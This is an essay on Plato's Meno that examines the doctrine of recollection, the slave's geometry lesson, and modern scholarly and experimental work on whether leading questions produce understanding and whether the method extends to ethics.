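Ordinary forgetting shows how recollection could answer Meno's paradox. A man who has forgotten his neighbour's name has a reason to search for it, because he cannot say it, and he can find it, because he has not lost it altogether. If someone suggests "Peter", he says no, but when he hears "Martin" he knows at once that it is right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, having forgotten something that one can still remember is a state between complete knowledge and pure ignorance, which Meno's dilemma did not allow for. Recollection would also explain how people could recognize the truth about virtue when they met it, as the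 man recognizes the name.

Meno asks Socrates to teach him that learning is recollection. Socrates accuses him of setting a trap, since teaching it would contradict his claim that there is no teaching, only recollection. But he agrees to show what he means, and asks Meno to call over one of his slaves.

### Doubling the square

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long. The slave knows that a square has four equal sides, and he works out that this one covers four square feet. He says that a square twice as large would cover eight. Socrates asks how long the larger square's sides would be (82b–e). In Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, the slave replies, "Clearly, Socrates, double."

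He makes two attempts in all:

- **Four feet:** Socrates draws the larger square, and the slave sees that it contains four squares the size of the original. It covers 16 square feet, which is four times the original area and not twice (82e–83c).
- **Three feet:** the slave agrees that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four, so he tries three. But three times three is nine (83c–e).

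Socrates asks again, adding that the slave can point to the line if he would rather not count. The slave swears that he does not know (84a). The offer to let him point matters because he could never have reached the answer by counting. The side is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly.

After discussing the slave's puzzlement with Meno, Socrates builds a new figure (84d–85b):

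1. He puts four squares of four square feet together to make one large square of 16. The slave agrees that this is four times the original, when they wanted twice.
2. Socrates draws a line from corner to corner of each small square, so that the four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle.
3. He asks how large the tilted square is, and the slave says he does not understand.
4. Socrates asks smaller questions. Each line cuts a small square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, and the original square contains two. Four is twice two.
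5. The tilted square is therefore twice the original and covers eight square feet. Socrates asks which line it comes from, and the slave points to the one that runs from corner to corner. Socrates tells him that experts call it the diagonal.

The last step works because each half covers two square feet, so the four halves cover eight. The tilted square also takes in half of each of the four small squares that make up the large one, so its area is half of 16, which is again eight.

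### What Socrates infers

Many readers have complained that Socrates' questions gave the answer away. Meno does not, and when Socrates asks whether the slave expressed any opinion that was not his own, he says no. Socrates then argues as follows (85b–86b):

1. The slave did not know the answer, so people can have true opinions in them about things they do not know.
2. Questions have just stirred these opinions up in him, like a dream. If someone asks him about the same things many times and in many ways, he will end up knowing them as accurately as anyone.
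3. He will then have recovered knowledge from within himself, and to do this is to recollect.
4. He either acquired this knowledge at some time or always had it.
5. Nobody has taught him geometry in this life. So he had already learned it at some other time, when he was not a human being.
6. True opinions are therefore in him both when he is a human being and when he is not, and at every time he is one or the other. So his soul has for all time been in the condition of having learned.
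7. If the truth about things is always in the soul, the soul is immortal.

Gentzler explains why step 2 mentions many ways of asking. If the slave only answered the same question repeatedly, he would gain practice but no better reason for his answer. Different questions about the same square could give him better reasons.

Step 5 is much weaker, because the slave may have worked out the answer for the first time that afternoon, using what he already knew about counting, halves and squares. People often reach conclusions that nobody taught them, and they do not need to have reached them before. In step 6, Socrates assumes what he wants to prove. There may have been a time before the slave's soul existed, when he was not a human being but had no opinions either.

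### Tying opinions down

Socrates returns to recollection near the end of the dialogue, when Meno wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move. An untied statue is not worth much, because it runs off like a runaway slave, but a tied one is very valuable. True opinions also run off until someone ties them down by "working out the reason", which turns them into knowledge. Socrates reminds Meno that they have agreed to call this recollection (97d–98a).

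Lamb translates the phrase as "causal reasoning". In *Anamnesis in the Meno* (1965), Vlastos objects that this translation suggests laws of nature, although the reason may be purely logical, as when premises are the reason for a conclusion.

The slave still has several reasons to work out. He has agreed that the diagonal cuts a square in half, but he has not said why it must. Socrates gets him to agree that the tilted figure has four equal sides, but a squashed diamond has those too. The figure is a square because it also has right angles, each made of two half right angles. The slave would also need to see that the result holds for a square of any size. For example, a square with sides of five feet covers 25 square feet, and the square on its diagonal covers 50. If he understood all this, a clever speaker could not talk him back into thinking that doubling the side doubles the area.

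Socrates says he is only guessing about much of this, but he counts the difference between true opinion and knowledge among the few things he would claim to know (98b).

### What was in the slave before the lesson?

Within about a page, Socrates says that the slave has true opinions in him, that he will recover knowledge from within himself, and that the truth about things is always in the soul. Scholars disagree about which of these descriptions is basic.

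Scott and others think that the slave was born with knowledge. Their best evidence is that at 85d Socrates asks when the slave acquired the knowledge "which he now has". On their view the knowledge is latent. The slave has it but cannot yet use it, like a man who cannot think of his neighbour's name. Gentzler reports that Nicholas White concluded from this, in response to Meno's dilemma, that people cannot search for what they do not know but can search for what they know and have forgotten. But Socrates has just said twice that the slave does not know, so defenders of latent knowledge must say that the slave knows in one sense and not in another, and Socrates never draws that distinction.

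Gentzler thinks the slave had unconscious true opinions, which fits Socrates' words at 85c and 86a better. But the slave began by saying confidently that doubling the side doubles the square, so he must have held a false opinion consciously and a true one unconsciously. That is possible if the true opinion was stored out of reach, like an old memory. Gentzler also allows that the true opinion may have been only a readiness to accept the truth when it came up. In that case, saying the opinion was in him all along is a little misleading.

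Fine holds that the soul had knowledge before birth but lost it, so no one is born with knowledge. She points out that someone can forget a thing so completely that he no longer knows it. Her reading is supported by Socrates' instruction to Meno to try to recollect what he does not now know (86b). But it has to explain how lost knowledge can still help. Perhaps it leaves a tendency behind, just as a woman who spoke Polish as a small child and has forgotten every word might still learn it faster than a beginner.

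Bronstein and Schwab (2019), in *Is Plato an Innatist in the Meno?*, reject both innate knowledge and Fine's view. They argue that people are born with contents they do not yet know but can come to know. These contents are like the news in an unopened letter, which nobody in the house knows or even believes yet. This view fits the remark that the truth is always in the soul. It is harder to reconcile with the remark that true *opinions* were in the slave, since a person has to accept something for it to be his opinion.

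### A capacity to see what follows

On the most modest reading, the slave started with hardly any knowledge of geometry. Vlastos points out that Plato never speaks of latent or potential knowledge when he discusses recollection. He argues that to recover knowledge from inside oneself is to reach it with one's own mind, and that the knowledge need not have been there already. He takes the remark that the truth is always in the soul to mean that everyone has some knowledge and can see logical connections, and so can extend that knowledge without limit.

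Vlastos thinks a lesson in arithmetic would have served almost as well. A child who knows that three and seven make ten, and who sees that regrouping a sum does not change the total, can work out that thirteen and seven make twenty. The slave reasons in a similar way. Socrates puts most of his questions in the form "if this side were two feet, how large would the whole be?", and the slave works out what would follow without measuring anything.

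This is the most believable account of the lesson, but it gives Meno less than he needs. Vlastos himself explains why in a note about definitions. Logic can show that a definition of virtue is false if the definition conflicts with a case or with something else the respondent knows. But nobody can prove a definition true by going through every case of virtue. Nor can anyone derive it from other known truths about virtue, because Socrates holds that people know no such truths until they know what virtue is. If recollection is only the ability to see what follows from what, it explains how people can refute wrong answers but not how they could recognize the right one.

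To recognize the right definition, people would need something in them that concerns virtue itself. Innate knowledge, innate opinions, innate contents, or a tendency left over from earlier knowledge would each provide this. The readings of recollection that best answer Meno therefore also require us to accept the most.

### How much of learning is recollection?

Socrates says that learning is "wholly" recollection, and Meno takes him to mean that nobody ever learns. Fine thinks Meno misunderstands Socrates, who is explaining what learning is without denying that it happens, just as someone can say that lightning is an electrical discharge without denying that lightning exists.

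Socrates can hardly mean that every kind of learning is recollection, however. If the soul has literally learned everything, it once knew the weather on a particular day five centuries from now. Fine suggests a narrower range, since Socrates mentions "virtue and other things" and later says that the slave could do the same with all of geometry and every other branch of study (85e). The soul may have known before birth what virtue is without knowing who would turn out to be virtuous or which road leads to Larissa.

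Scholars also dispute which stage of learning counts as recollection. Alexander Nehamas restricted it to the final step from true opinion to knowledge. The text supports him well, because Socrates describes recollection as recovering *knowledge* and later identifies it with tying opinions down. But the slave does not reach knowledge, so on this reading he does not finish recollecting anything, even though Socrates called him over to show Meno what recollection is. Nehamas replied that the lesson represents recollection because it is part of the process. On his view, once someone has drawn out enough true opinions about a subject, those opinions together make up the explanation. Gentzler answers that drawing out true opinions is then already recollection, even by Nehamas's account.

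She is right about this, but her own view of when recollection begins is odd. Following Scott, she argues that recollection should explain what the slave does well, so his two wrong answers cannot be recollections. She concludes that he recollects nothing until he reaches the diagonal. Yet just after the first mistake, Socrates tells Meno to watch the slave recollecting in the proper order (82e), and after the second he remarks on how far the slave has come in recollecting (84a). It is simpler to take recollection as the whole process, including the removal of errors, as Fine does. Ruling out wrong names is likewise part of trying to remember the right one.

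### Recognition and the first learning

If the soul learned about virtue before birth, Meno could ask his third question again about that earlier learning. How did the soul know that it had found what it was looking for?

The German philosopher Leibniz, writing around 1704, saw that this leads to a regress. If all knowledge is recollection, the soul's earlier knowledge was also recollection, and so it came from knowledge that was earlier still. Fine sets out the choices this leaves:

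- **The soul learned in some other way.** It might have grasped virtue directly before birth, without searching. But if souls can learn without recollection, it is unclear why people now need it. Perhaps having a body gets in the way, though Socrates does not say so in the *Meno*.
- **The soul learned by recollecting.** Every act of learning then depends on an earlier one, and the series has no beginning. Fine thinks Socrates could accept this, since he believes that souls have always existed.
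- **The soul never learned.** It has always known, so there was no first discovery to explain.

The translator of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* thinks that Plato had the regress in view, because at 86a Socrates says that the soul has for all time been in a state of "having learned", not that it learned at some moment. This wording favours the reading that the soul has always known. That reading stops the regress, but without explaining how anyone first came to know the truth. Leibniz preferred to call some truths innate and drop the earlier lives, since they only postpone the problem.

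An endless past is not absurd, but it does not explain recognition. If every soul recognized virtue because it had recognized virtue before, each recognition would be explained by an earlier one, but nothing would explain why any of them was correct. A false opinion that souls had carried from life to life forever could be explained in the same way.

Even if the soul's earlier knowledge was genuine, people still need a way to tell a memory from a guess. The man who hears "Martin" feels sure, but people also feel sure of names that turn out to be wrong. The slave felt sure that the side was four feet, and he discovered his mistake by counting squares, not by any feeling of familiarity. He could check the diagonal in the same way because he knew from the start that he wanted eight square feet. Recollection could therefore explain why people's sense of having found the truth is often right,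 but it gives them no way to know when to trust that sense. In the one lesson Plato shows, the slave relies on arithmetic for that.

The geometry lesson does refute the dilemma as Socrates worded it, whether or not the slave had past lives. According to the dilemma, nobody can search for what he does not know, but the slave did not know the side of the larger square and still searched for it.

### Support for the elenchus

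Recollection may also be meant to give the elenchus the new defence that Vlastos thought Plato was looking for. Gentzler works out in more detail how it could do this.

The elenchus would reveal no conflict in someone whose false opinions about virtue were consistent with one another. Gentzler therefore argues that Socrates needs people to be fairly good at judging particular cases before they can define anything. They also need to be able to keep judging new cases correctly, because countless false definitions fit any limited set of correct judgements. A persistent questioner can then eventually find a case that a false definition gets wrong.

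Gentzler suggests that unconscious true opinions about what virtue is would explain this ability. She compares them to a speaker's grasp of grammar. Most people can hear that a sentence is wrong long before they can state the rule it breaks, and many never learn to state it. Similarly, someone might see that his sister is brave even though his definition of courage excludes her. When he works out a better definition, he brings to mind the opinion that had been guiding him.

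This also bears on the problem of the elenchus. When the slave's first answer conflicted with his method of finding areas by multiplying the sides, he could have kept the answer and dropped the method. Instead he gave up the false opinion and kept the true one, and he did the same with his second answer. If people generally do this, cross-examination will tend to leave them with true opinions, even though no single refutation proves anything.

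Norman Gulley had proposed a simpler connection, that questioning leads people to see that certain statements are undeniably true. Gentzler objects that, if so, it would hardly matter how people brought these statements to mind, and Socrates would have no special reason to look for contradictions. She adds that a person who misjudged most cases would reject the correct definition of virtue even if it came to mind, because it would conflict with so much else he believed.

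Her account is the best explanation of why Plato might have put recollection and the elenchus in the same dialogue. But it explains why the elenchus succeeds, so it can support the elenchus only if the elenchus does sometimes succeed. Although the slave succeeds in geometry, nobody in the *Meno* succeeds in defining virtue. Gentzler thinks Plato chose geometry because people disagree about it less, and then relied on a similarity between mathematics and ethics.

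Even if that likeness holds, the benefit comes only in the long run. Gentzler allows that people who have met few kinds of cases may hold many false opinions, and that their teachers may have an interest in keeping them that way. Recollection would give such people a reason to keep answering questions, but it would not have enabled Polus to know, on the day he lost the argument to Socrates, whether he had given up the right belief.

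### The *Phaedo*'s version

Plato returns to recollection in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates argues that people see sticks as equal but also see that they fall short of perfect equality. To notice this they must already know what equality is, and they have made such judgements ever since they began to use their senses, so they must have known it before birth (74a–75c). He says that the same holds for the fine, the good, the just and the holy (75c–d), so recollection clearly covers moral standards. Vlastos points out that in the *Meno* only questions awaken opinions, while in the *Phaedo* seeing and hearing can too. Socrates also says in the *Phaedo* that people lose this knowledge when they are born, which fits Fine's reading better than the view that knowledge is innate. But the *Phaedo* may not be a reliable guide to the *Meno*, which is earlier. *The Phaedo's Rejection of the Meno's Theory*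 (2000), as its title indicates, treats the two versions as conflicting. It also notes that recollection appears explicitly in only one other dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, in a passage so full of myth that readers need not take it literally.

### How much Socrates would insist on

When Socrates introduces the doctrine, he says that he trusts it to be true (81e). He is more careful after the lesson. When Meno says that Socrates seems to be right, though he cannot say how, Socrates replies that he would insist only that it does people good to believe they should search (86b–c).

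Some scholars have concluded that Socrates never meant the doctrine of recollection seriously. According to Giasoumi, in *Myth, Virtue, and Method in Plato's Meno*, Roslyn Weiss gives three reasons. Socrates presents recollection as a myth. He borrows it from other people, although he had stopped Meno from relying on what others say. He also hints that the priests he heard it from wanted to justify their own ceremonies. Giasoumi replies that if the myth were not a serious answer, the search for virtue should have ended there, but it continues with a new method. In her view, the myth gives Meno a true opinion that makes him brave enough to keep searching.

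That reply shows only that the myth was useful. A false story can also encourage people, and Socrates' own defence at 86b–c appeals to how believing in the search affects them. R. S. Bluck, an editor of the *Meno*, concluded that Socrates leaves Meno with a moral decision. Nobody has proved that people can or cannot find what they do not know, so Meno must choose which to believe.

The choice is not quite so even, because Meno has just watched his slave discover something the slave did not know. This gives Meno good reason to think some searches succeed, so he can accept Socrates' advice without believing in past lives. But he has not seen anyone find out what virtue is.

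## Did Meno's slave see the answer or follow leading questions?

The slave's success satisfies Meno, but many readers suspect that Socrates supplied the answer. Socrates draws the line that solves the problem, asks questions that expect a yes, and finally tells the slave that the line is called the diagonal. These readers argue that the slave could have given the same replies without seeing why the answer is right. If he merely went along with Socrates, he did not discover the answer.

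### How much the questions give away

In Benjamin Jowett's translation, which McGill University's *Plato's Meno* reprints, the slave replies about fifty times. In roughly seven replies out of ten he only agrees or disagrees. But some questions give away much more than others:

- **"Try and see if you can tell me how much it will be."** Socrates is asking for the side of the eight-foot square. The slave has to produce a length himself, although he has just agreed that it lies between two feet and four, which points him to three.
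- **"And how much are three times three feet?"** This tells the slave which sum to do but leaves the result to him.
- **"does not this line, reaching from corner to corner, bisect each of these spaces?"** Socrates has just drawn the diagonal. His question contains the main idea of the solution, and its wording expects a yes.
- **"And from what line do you get this figure?"** The diagonals are now the only lines around the tilted square, so the slave just has to point to one.

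Once Socrates has drawn the diagonals, the slave contributes four small numbers and that one gesture, and he never proposes a line of his own. Some of Socrates' "questions" are plain statements, as when he announces that doubling the line has made the space four times as large and the slave answers "True". Before drawing the diagonals, Socrates challenges Meno to catch him telling or explaining anything to the slave (84d), and a stricter observer than Meno would have caught him. Stone (2010) reports in *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno* that Roslyn Weiss calls the whole demonstration a "farce" that could convince only gullible people.

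### What the wrong answers show

Defenders of the lesson usually argue that the slave would not have made his two mistakes, answering four feet and then three, if Socrates had been giving him the right answer. Fine accepts that Socrates asks leading questions but denies that he feeds the slave the answers. In her view, Socrates deliberately misleads the slave to show that he must work things out for himself, and tells him to say what he thinks (83d).

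This defence is weaker than it looks, because Fine also says that the slave goes wrong by relying uncritically on Socrates. Socrates asks for the side of "that double square", and the slave says it will be double. Socrates then asks whether four such lines will make a space of eight feet, and the slave wrongly says yes. People who always follow the questioner will follow misleading questions too. The mistakes therefore show that Socrates had not yet given the answer away, but not that the slave was thinking for himself.

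The slave's second mistake was at least sensible. Fine cites R. M. Dancy's remark that for Greek mathematicians of the time, three was the only number between two and four, so the slave gave the best numerical answer he had.

The way the slave abandons his answers is better evidence. He knows that the square must have an area of eight square feet, and Socrates' questions have just led him to propose a side of three feet. Yet when Socrates asks what three times three is, he says nine. Someone who only wanted to please would have had no reason to contradict his own answer. Vlastos thinks the correction of the two mistakes is for practical purposes a proof that neither four feet nor three can be the side, given the rule that a square's area is its side multiplied by itself. Nobody states this rule in general terms, and Socrates has to introduce it with a figure two feet by one, but the slave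 applies it correctly each time.

The evidence that the slave sees the answer is weaker for the diagonal. He counts the halves for himself, but he accepts that each diagonal cuts a square in half only because Socrates asks him whether it does. Before he counted, he was just as ready to agree that a square with four-foot sides had an area of eight square feet.

### Supplying an answer and supplying the grounds for it

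People can check an answer that someone else has supplied, such as the factors of 8,051. Likewise, Socrates can suggest the diagonal, but the slave's reason for accepting it is that the tilted square contains twice as many half-squares as the original.

In *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Haslanger outlines two replies to the charge that Socrates led the slave to the answer. One is that Socrates gave the slave options but left him to judge which were correct, so the slave did not rely on him as an authority. The other is that two people who did not know the answer could have had a similar discussion, and so could one person thinking alone.

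The point about two ignorant people is a good one. Friends who tried different lines until they drew the diagonal could have counted the halves as the slave does, without relying on anyone's authority. But they might have taken all week to think of the diagonal, so Socrates' help did matter for finding the answer. Haslanger's other reply assumes what is in dispute. The slave was free to judge for himself, but his "yes" would sound the same if he had just trusted Socrates about the halves.

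Fine also replies to people who think that the slave succeeded only because Socrates knew the answer. She points out that Socrates never claims to know any geometry, and that by his own strict standards he may have only a well-founded true opinion. She suggests that this is also why he denies teaching the slave, since he thinks that teachers must have knowledge. Other scholars, such as Daniel Devereux, take him to mean only that he is not giving the slave information to absorb passively. Either reading may explain what Socrates means by "teach", but the suspicion that the slave depended on him remains, because Socrates understood enough geometry to draw the right line.

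Stone goes further and argues that leading questions are the normal way to teach mathematics, and the only effective one. An instructor who asks students to prove a theorem has already implied that it is true, and textbooks often add a hint about how to begin, but students can still come to understand the proof. Stone is probably wrong that nothing else works, but his examples show that a leading question can produce understanding. They can't show that a student understood on a particular occasion, and Stone says that students' knowledge is secure only after they have answered such questions many times.

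### Augustine on words and judgement

The Christian philosopher Augustine of Hippo gave a general argument that a learner has to do the judging. He made it in *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a conversation with his son Adeodatus that he wrote in about 389 CE. It has two parts:

1. Words are signs, and a sign teaches nothing to people who do not know what it stands for. Augustine's example is *sarabarae*, a rare word in the Latin Book of Daniel. If someone tells him that it means a kind of head covering, he understands only because he already knows what heads and coverings are.
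2. Even when people understand a statement, they still have to find out whether it is true. If it concerns something visible, they must look. If it concerns something that only the mind can grasp, they must consult the truth within them, which Augustine identifies with Christ.

Teachers can therefore prompt their students but cannot see the truth for them. Augustine asks who would be foolish enough to send his son to school to learn what the teacher thinks (14.45). Good students listen to the explanation and then consider for themselves whether it is true.

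Augustine applies this to questioning as well (12.40). People often deny something when first asked about it, then affirm it after further questions. Augustine thinks this happens because they could not take in the whole matter at once, and the questions directed them to one part at a time. This closely fits the end of the geometry lesson, where the slave cannot say how large the tilted square is until Socrates asks about the halves.

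Augustine did not think the slave needed a past life to see the answer. In his later work *On the Trinity*, he objected that almost anyone can follow such a lesson, but few people can have been geometers in an earlier life because geometers are so rare. His argument about judgement does not need an inner teacher either, because nobody can grasp a reason on someone else's behalf, however people come to grasp reasons.

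The argument shows what must happen for a student to understand, but not that any particular student has understood. Augustine himself says that people believe many things they do not understand, such as the story in Daniel of the three young men who walked out of a furnace unharmed (11.37). The slave may have believed Socrates about the diagonal in the same way. Plato's text cannot settle this, because Socrates stops his questioning as soon as the slave gives the right answer.

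### Modern people answer Socrates' questions

In Argentina, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues put Socrates' fifty questions to educated adults and adolescents (*From ancient Greece to modern education*, 2011). Where the slave had made a mistake, the vast majority made the same one, although many other mistakes were possible. After the dialogue, the researchers tested transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new case, by asking participants to double a square of a different size. Almost half failed, although they had just followed every step of the argument.

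The researchers take the shared mistakes as evidence of intuitions that have lasted more than 24 centuries. They may be right, since beginners often assume that doubling a square's side doubles its area. But everyone heard the same misleading questions, so we cannot tell from the mistakes alone how much they came from people's own intuitions rather than from Socrates' questions.

By the end of the dialogue, everyone questioned had said that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area of the original, and the last three questions had repeated the point in different words. Many people still could not use this fact minutes later.

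### A class of teenagers in Patagonia

Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, tested whether the lesson works in a classroom and what people learn from it. They assigned 81 teenagers, aged 14 to 18, to two summer science camps a week apart, and chose at random which camp would get the lesson. The 41 teenagers at that camp heard a 40-minute version with 23 questions and wrote down their answers. The lecturer could not respond to each teenager, so she made remarks such as "Many people think that the side should be 4". The 40 at the other camp did a quiet activity instead.

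All the teenagers in the lesson got the answer wrong the first two times, so none of them knew it beforehand. Nine could not answer the lesson's final question, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The others and the control group then had three minutes for each of nine problems.

On the first problem, doubling a square, 57% of the trained teenagers in the analysis succeeded, compared with none of the controls. Counting the nine excluded teenagers as failures would lower the figure to about 44%.

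In four of the remaining problems, the diagonal was useful:

- Draw a square with half the area of the original.
- Draw a triangle with the same area as the original.
- Draw a square with eight times the area.
- Double the area of a square swimming pool without cutting down the trees that stand just outside its four corners.

The other four problems were about areas but did not call for the diagonal. The average percentages of correct answers were as follows:

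| Group | Diagonal useful | Diagonal not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Had the lesson and doubled the square | 63% | 69% |
| Had the lesson but did not double the square | 17% | 56% |
| Had no lesson | 11% | 53% |

The teenagers who had doubled the square did far better than the others when the diagonal was useful, but not significantly better otherwise. So they had probably learned something about diagonals, rather than simply being better at geometry. Those who had followed the lesson but failed to double the square did not do significantly better than people who had never heard it. The researchers suspect that the successful teenagers already had the background they needed to understand the lesson.

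### Why only a new problem tells them apart

Goldin and colleagues point out that 78% of the trained teenagers would have passed if the examination had ended where Socrates ended his. More than two in five of these then failed to double a square, although their final answers in the lesson had been just as correct as those of the teenagers who understood. A teacher who hears only a "yes" therefore cannot know whether the student saw the answer or followed the questions.

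But the new problem has to differ enough from the lesson. The first test square measured two by two, like Plato's, so a teenager with a good memory could have copied the picture without knowing why it worked. Memory did help with drawing a square four times as large, a figure the lecturer had drawn twice. This was the only problem without a diagonal on which the trained teenagers did significantly better. The swimming pool is a better test, because the original square sits inside the answer and the trees make the resemblance harder to notice.

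In 2025, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave the chatbot ChatGPT Plato's problem of doubling a square. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, it used its own approach instead of the famous solution and made mistakes like a student's. They also gave it a harder version, which was to double a rectangle. According to Live Science's *Scientists asked ChatGPT to solve a math problem*, it replied that there was no geometric solution because a rectangle's diagonal would not work. In fact, you can draw a square on each of two adjacent sides and use the diagonals of those squares as the sides of a new rectangle, which has the same shape and twice the area. Remembering "use the diagonal" is not enough to find this solution, but someone who sees that a square's diagonal is always its side multiplied by the same number can work it out. The result concerns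 one chatbot from 2025 and doesn't show how later systems or people would do.

Someone who fails a new problem may still have understood something. Some of the teenagers who could not double the square went on to halve one or solve the pool problem, and the researchers think they may have needed more time to combine what they had learned. In an earlier study, the same researchers found more frontal lobe activity in people who failed the transfer question than in those who passed. They speculate that the people who failed were still forming the knowledge they lacked.

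The 2017 experiment has other limits. Teenagers at a science camp are probably keener on mathematics than most. The control group had no geometry lesson, so the results show that the questions taught some people something, but not whether they worked better than a direct explanation. The teenagers were given the problems immediately after the lesson, so the results do not show whether the successful ones' understanding lasted. Like the slave, they had gone through the questions only once, and Socrates thought that knowledge would take many times.

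## Does the geometry lesson carry over to ethics?

A teenager who has drawn a swimming pool twice the size of the original can prove it by calculating the area. The *Meno* gives no comparable way to prove a moral answer. Socrates says the soul can recollect virtue, but he never uses questions to lead anyone from a wrong answer about virtue to a right one. After the geometry lesson, Meno returns to his first question and Socrates switches to a different method.

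The gap between the geometry lesson and ethics may be partly due to the needs of the story. Ebrey points out that Socrates needed to show someone making a mistake and then reaching the right answer without deferring to anybody, and that mathematics is perfect for this. Meno's impatience then prevents a moral lesson, so the dialogue doesn't show one being tried and failing. Still, Socrates asks people to define virtues in several early dialogues, and none of those conversations ends with the right answer, as the slave's does.

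### Reasoning from a hypothesis

The new procedure also comes from geometry (86e–87b). A geometer who is asked whether a triangle of a certain area will fit inside a certain circle, with its corners on the circle, may not know, but he can say what the answer depends on. The passage is notoriously obscure. On the reading in the notes to Lamb's translation, the geometer tries to lay a rectangle of that area along the circle's diameter so that the space left over at the end has the same shape as the rectangle.

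If the circle's diameter is ten feet and the triangle's area is 32 square feet, a rectangle of that area can be eight feet long and four feet high. Laid along the diameter, it leaves two feet uncovered. The leftover space is two feet by four, which has the same proportions as the rectangle, so the triangle fits in the circle. It is eight feet wide and eight feet tall. If the area is 40 square feet, no rectangle of that area leaves a space with the same proportions, and no triangle of that size fits in the circle.

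Socrates treats virtue the same way when he says that whether people can teach it depends on whether it is knowledge. He then argues first that virtue must be knowledge, because only knowledge is always good, and later that it cannot be, because nobody teaches it.

The geometer can find out whether his condition holds by calculating. Socrates concludes from one set of plausible premises that his condition holds, and from another that it doesn't. As in an elenchus, the conflict shows that something is wrong but not what. Socrates blames the premise that only knowledge is always good, because he had overlooked true opinion (96d–97a). He could equally have blamed the premise that nobody teaches virtue. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras says that looking for a teacher of virtue is like looking for a teacher of Greek, since everyone in the city teaches both (327e–328a).

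Ebrey reads the argument that virtue cannot be taught as a collection of signs that fall short of proof, and defends it on those terms. Nobody teaches people to have curly hair, which is fair evidence that nobody can, but nobody taught calculus in Plato's time either, and people can learn it. Socrates would have to know what virtue is to know which of these it resembles. He also tells Protagoras that he has never thought virtue could be taught (319a–320b), so Ebrey thinks Socrates' own beliefs really do conflict. This is persuasive, and it sharpens the contrast with the slave, who resolved his own conflict within minutes by counting squares.

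### Virtue as a divine gift

When Socrates finally suggests that virtue is a divine gift, he compares good statesmen to oracles and prophets, who say many true things without understanding them (99c–100a). The one exception would be a statesman who could make someone else a statesman. He would be like Homer's seer Tiresias, who kept his wits in the underworld while the other dead flitted about as shadows.

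Many readers think Plato wants them to reject the idea that statesmen get their true opinions from the gods. Ebrey takes it seriously because it would explain how a politician could decide well for decades and still fail to pass on his virtue to his sons. It would also explain why he keeps his true opinions, since the gods could maintain them for as long as they liked. But Socrates wanted the slave to work out why his opinions were true. An inspired statesman has not done this, and if a false opinion came to him with the same force as the true ones, he could not tell the difference.

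The ending also seems to conflict with recollection. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Socrates and Meno agree that people have neither knowledge nor true belief by nature (98c–d), although Socrates had said earlier that the slave's true opinions were in him. The two statements are compatible if "by nature" means without effort or questioning.

Roslyn Weiss reverses the usual relation between geometry and ethics. According to a 2002 BMCR review of her book *Virtue in the Cave*, she thinks the slave simply receives a geometry lesson, and that only moral opinions are in the soul for questions to draw out. In her view, though, morality has no conclusive criteria, so moral inquiry can reach true opinion but never knowledge. This fits the ending of the *Meno*. It also makes it harder to explain how people recognize moral truth, because they need some other reason to think the opinions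 they have drawn out are true.

### Why people quarrel about justice and not about arithmetic

Plato describes the difference between geometry and ethics in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks what kind of disagreement turns people into enemies (7b–d). He says people use arithmetic to settle which of two numbers is greater, measuring to settle disputes about size, and weighing to settle disputes about weight. They become enemies when they disagree about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, or good and bad.

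The slave found his mistakes because he had two ways of getting at the area, his guess about the side and his multiplication, and they disagreed. His counting was less like measurement than it seems, since Socrates was drawing in the sand and no ruler would have shown that the side was exactly the square root of eight. People often have a similar check in ethics, because they can reach a verdict by applying a rule or by reacting to a case. Before thinking about their rule on debts, they can see that they should not return a mad friend's weapons. But the slave's multiplication had a different source from his guess, and in ethics there is no guarantee of such independence, since a person's moral rules and his reactions to cases may both come from his parents.

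People also dispute the starting points in ethics, whereas Socrates and the slave agree about what a square is. Socrates says that even in court, though, nobody argues that a man who has killed wrongfully should escape punishment. People argue about who did wrong, what he did and when (8b–e). But agreeing that wrongful killing should be punished doesn't settle which killings are wrongful. When Socrates asks for proof that all the gods condemn the death of the labourer in the ditch, Euthyphro says giving it is perhaps "no small task" (9a–b).

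Mathematicians have also disputed starting points, such as whether exactly one parallel to a line passes through a point not on it. They can still work out what follows from each assumption, much as Socrates does with his hypothesis. Euthyphro has to do more than this, because he must decide whether to prosecute his father.

People also tend to have more at stake in moral questions than in geometrical ones. The slave gains nothing if the side is four feet long, but his master gains a great deal if slavery is just. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes remarked in 1651 that if a theorem about triangles had threatened powerful men, they would have burned the geometry books. This explains why moral disputes last, even if they have right answers. It also suggests asking people who have nothing to gain, which works for a quarrel between two neighbours but less well for a practice from which every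 citizen profits.

Finally, Socrates and the slave mean the same thing by "double", but Meno, unlike Socrates, takes "virtue" to mean something close to power. A questioner can often avoid this problem by dropping the disputed word and asking, for example, whether a man may leave a killer tied up in a ditch while sending for advice. People who answer differently disagree about what to do, however they define "just".

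The lack of an independent check is therefore the most serious of these differences, because such a check would let people test their starting points and see where their interests had misled them.

### Self-evident principles

Anyone who rejects past lives but wants to keep Plato's model needs to explain what else in people could guide them to the truth about virtue. One answer is that some moral principles are self-evident to anyone who thinks about them properly. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) applied this to what he called prima facie duties, which a person ought to carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. Examples include keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning kindnesses and not injuring others.

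His account of how people come to see these principles is close to the geometry lesson. Children notice that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same holds for balls on a wire, and by reflecting on such cases they see that two and two must make four. Similarly, people first see that they ought to keep particular promises, and later that any promise creates a duty.

Ross also supplies a question that Socrates could have asked. If keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, but breaking it would let you do 1,001 units of good for a man you have promised nothing, should you break it? Ross thinks not. A respondent who agreed with him, after claiming that the right act is always the one that does the most good, would discover that he did not believe his own claim. He might also recognize something about promises that he had never put into words.

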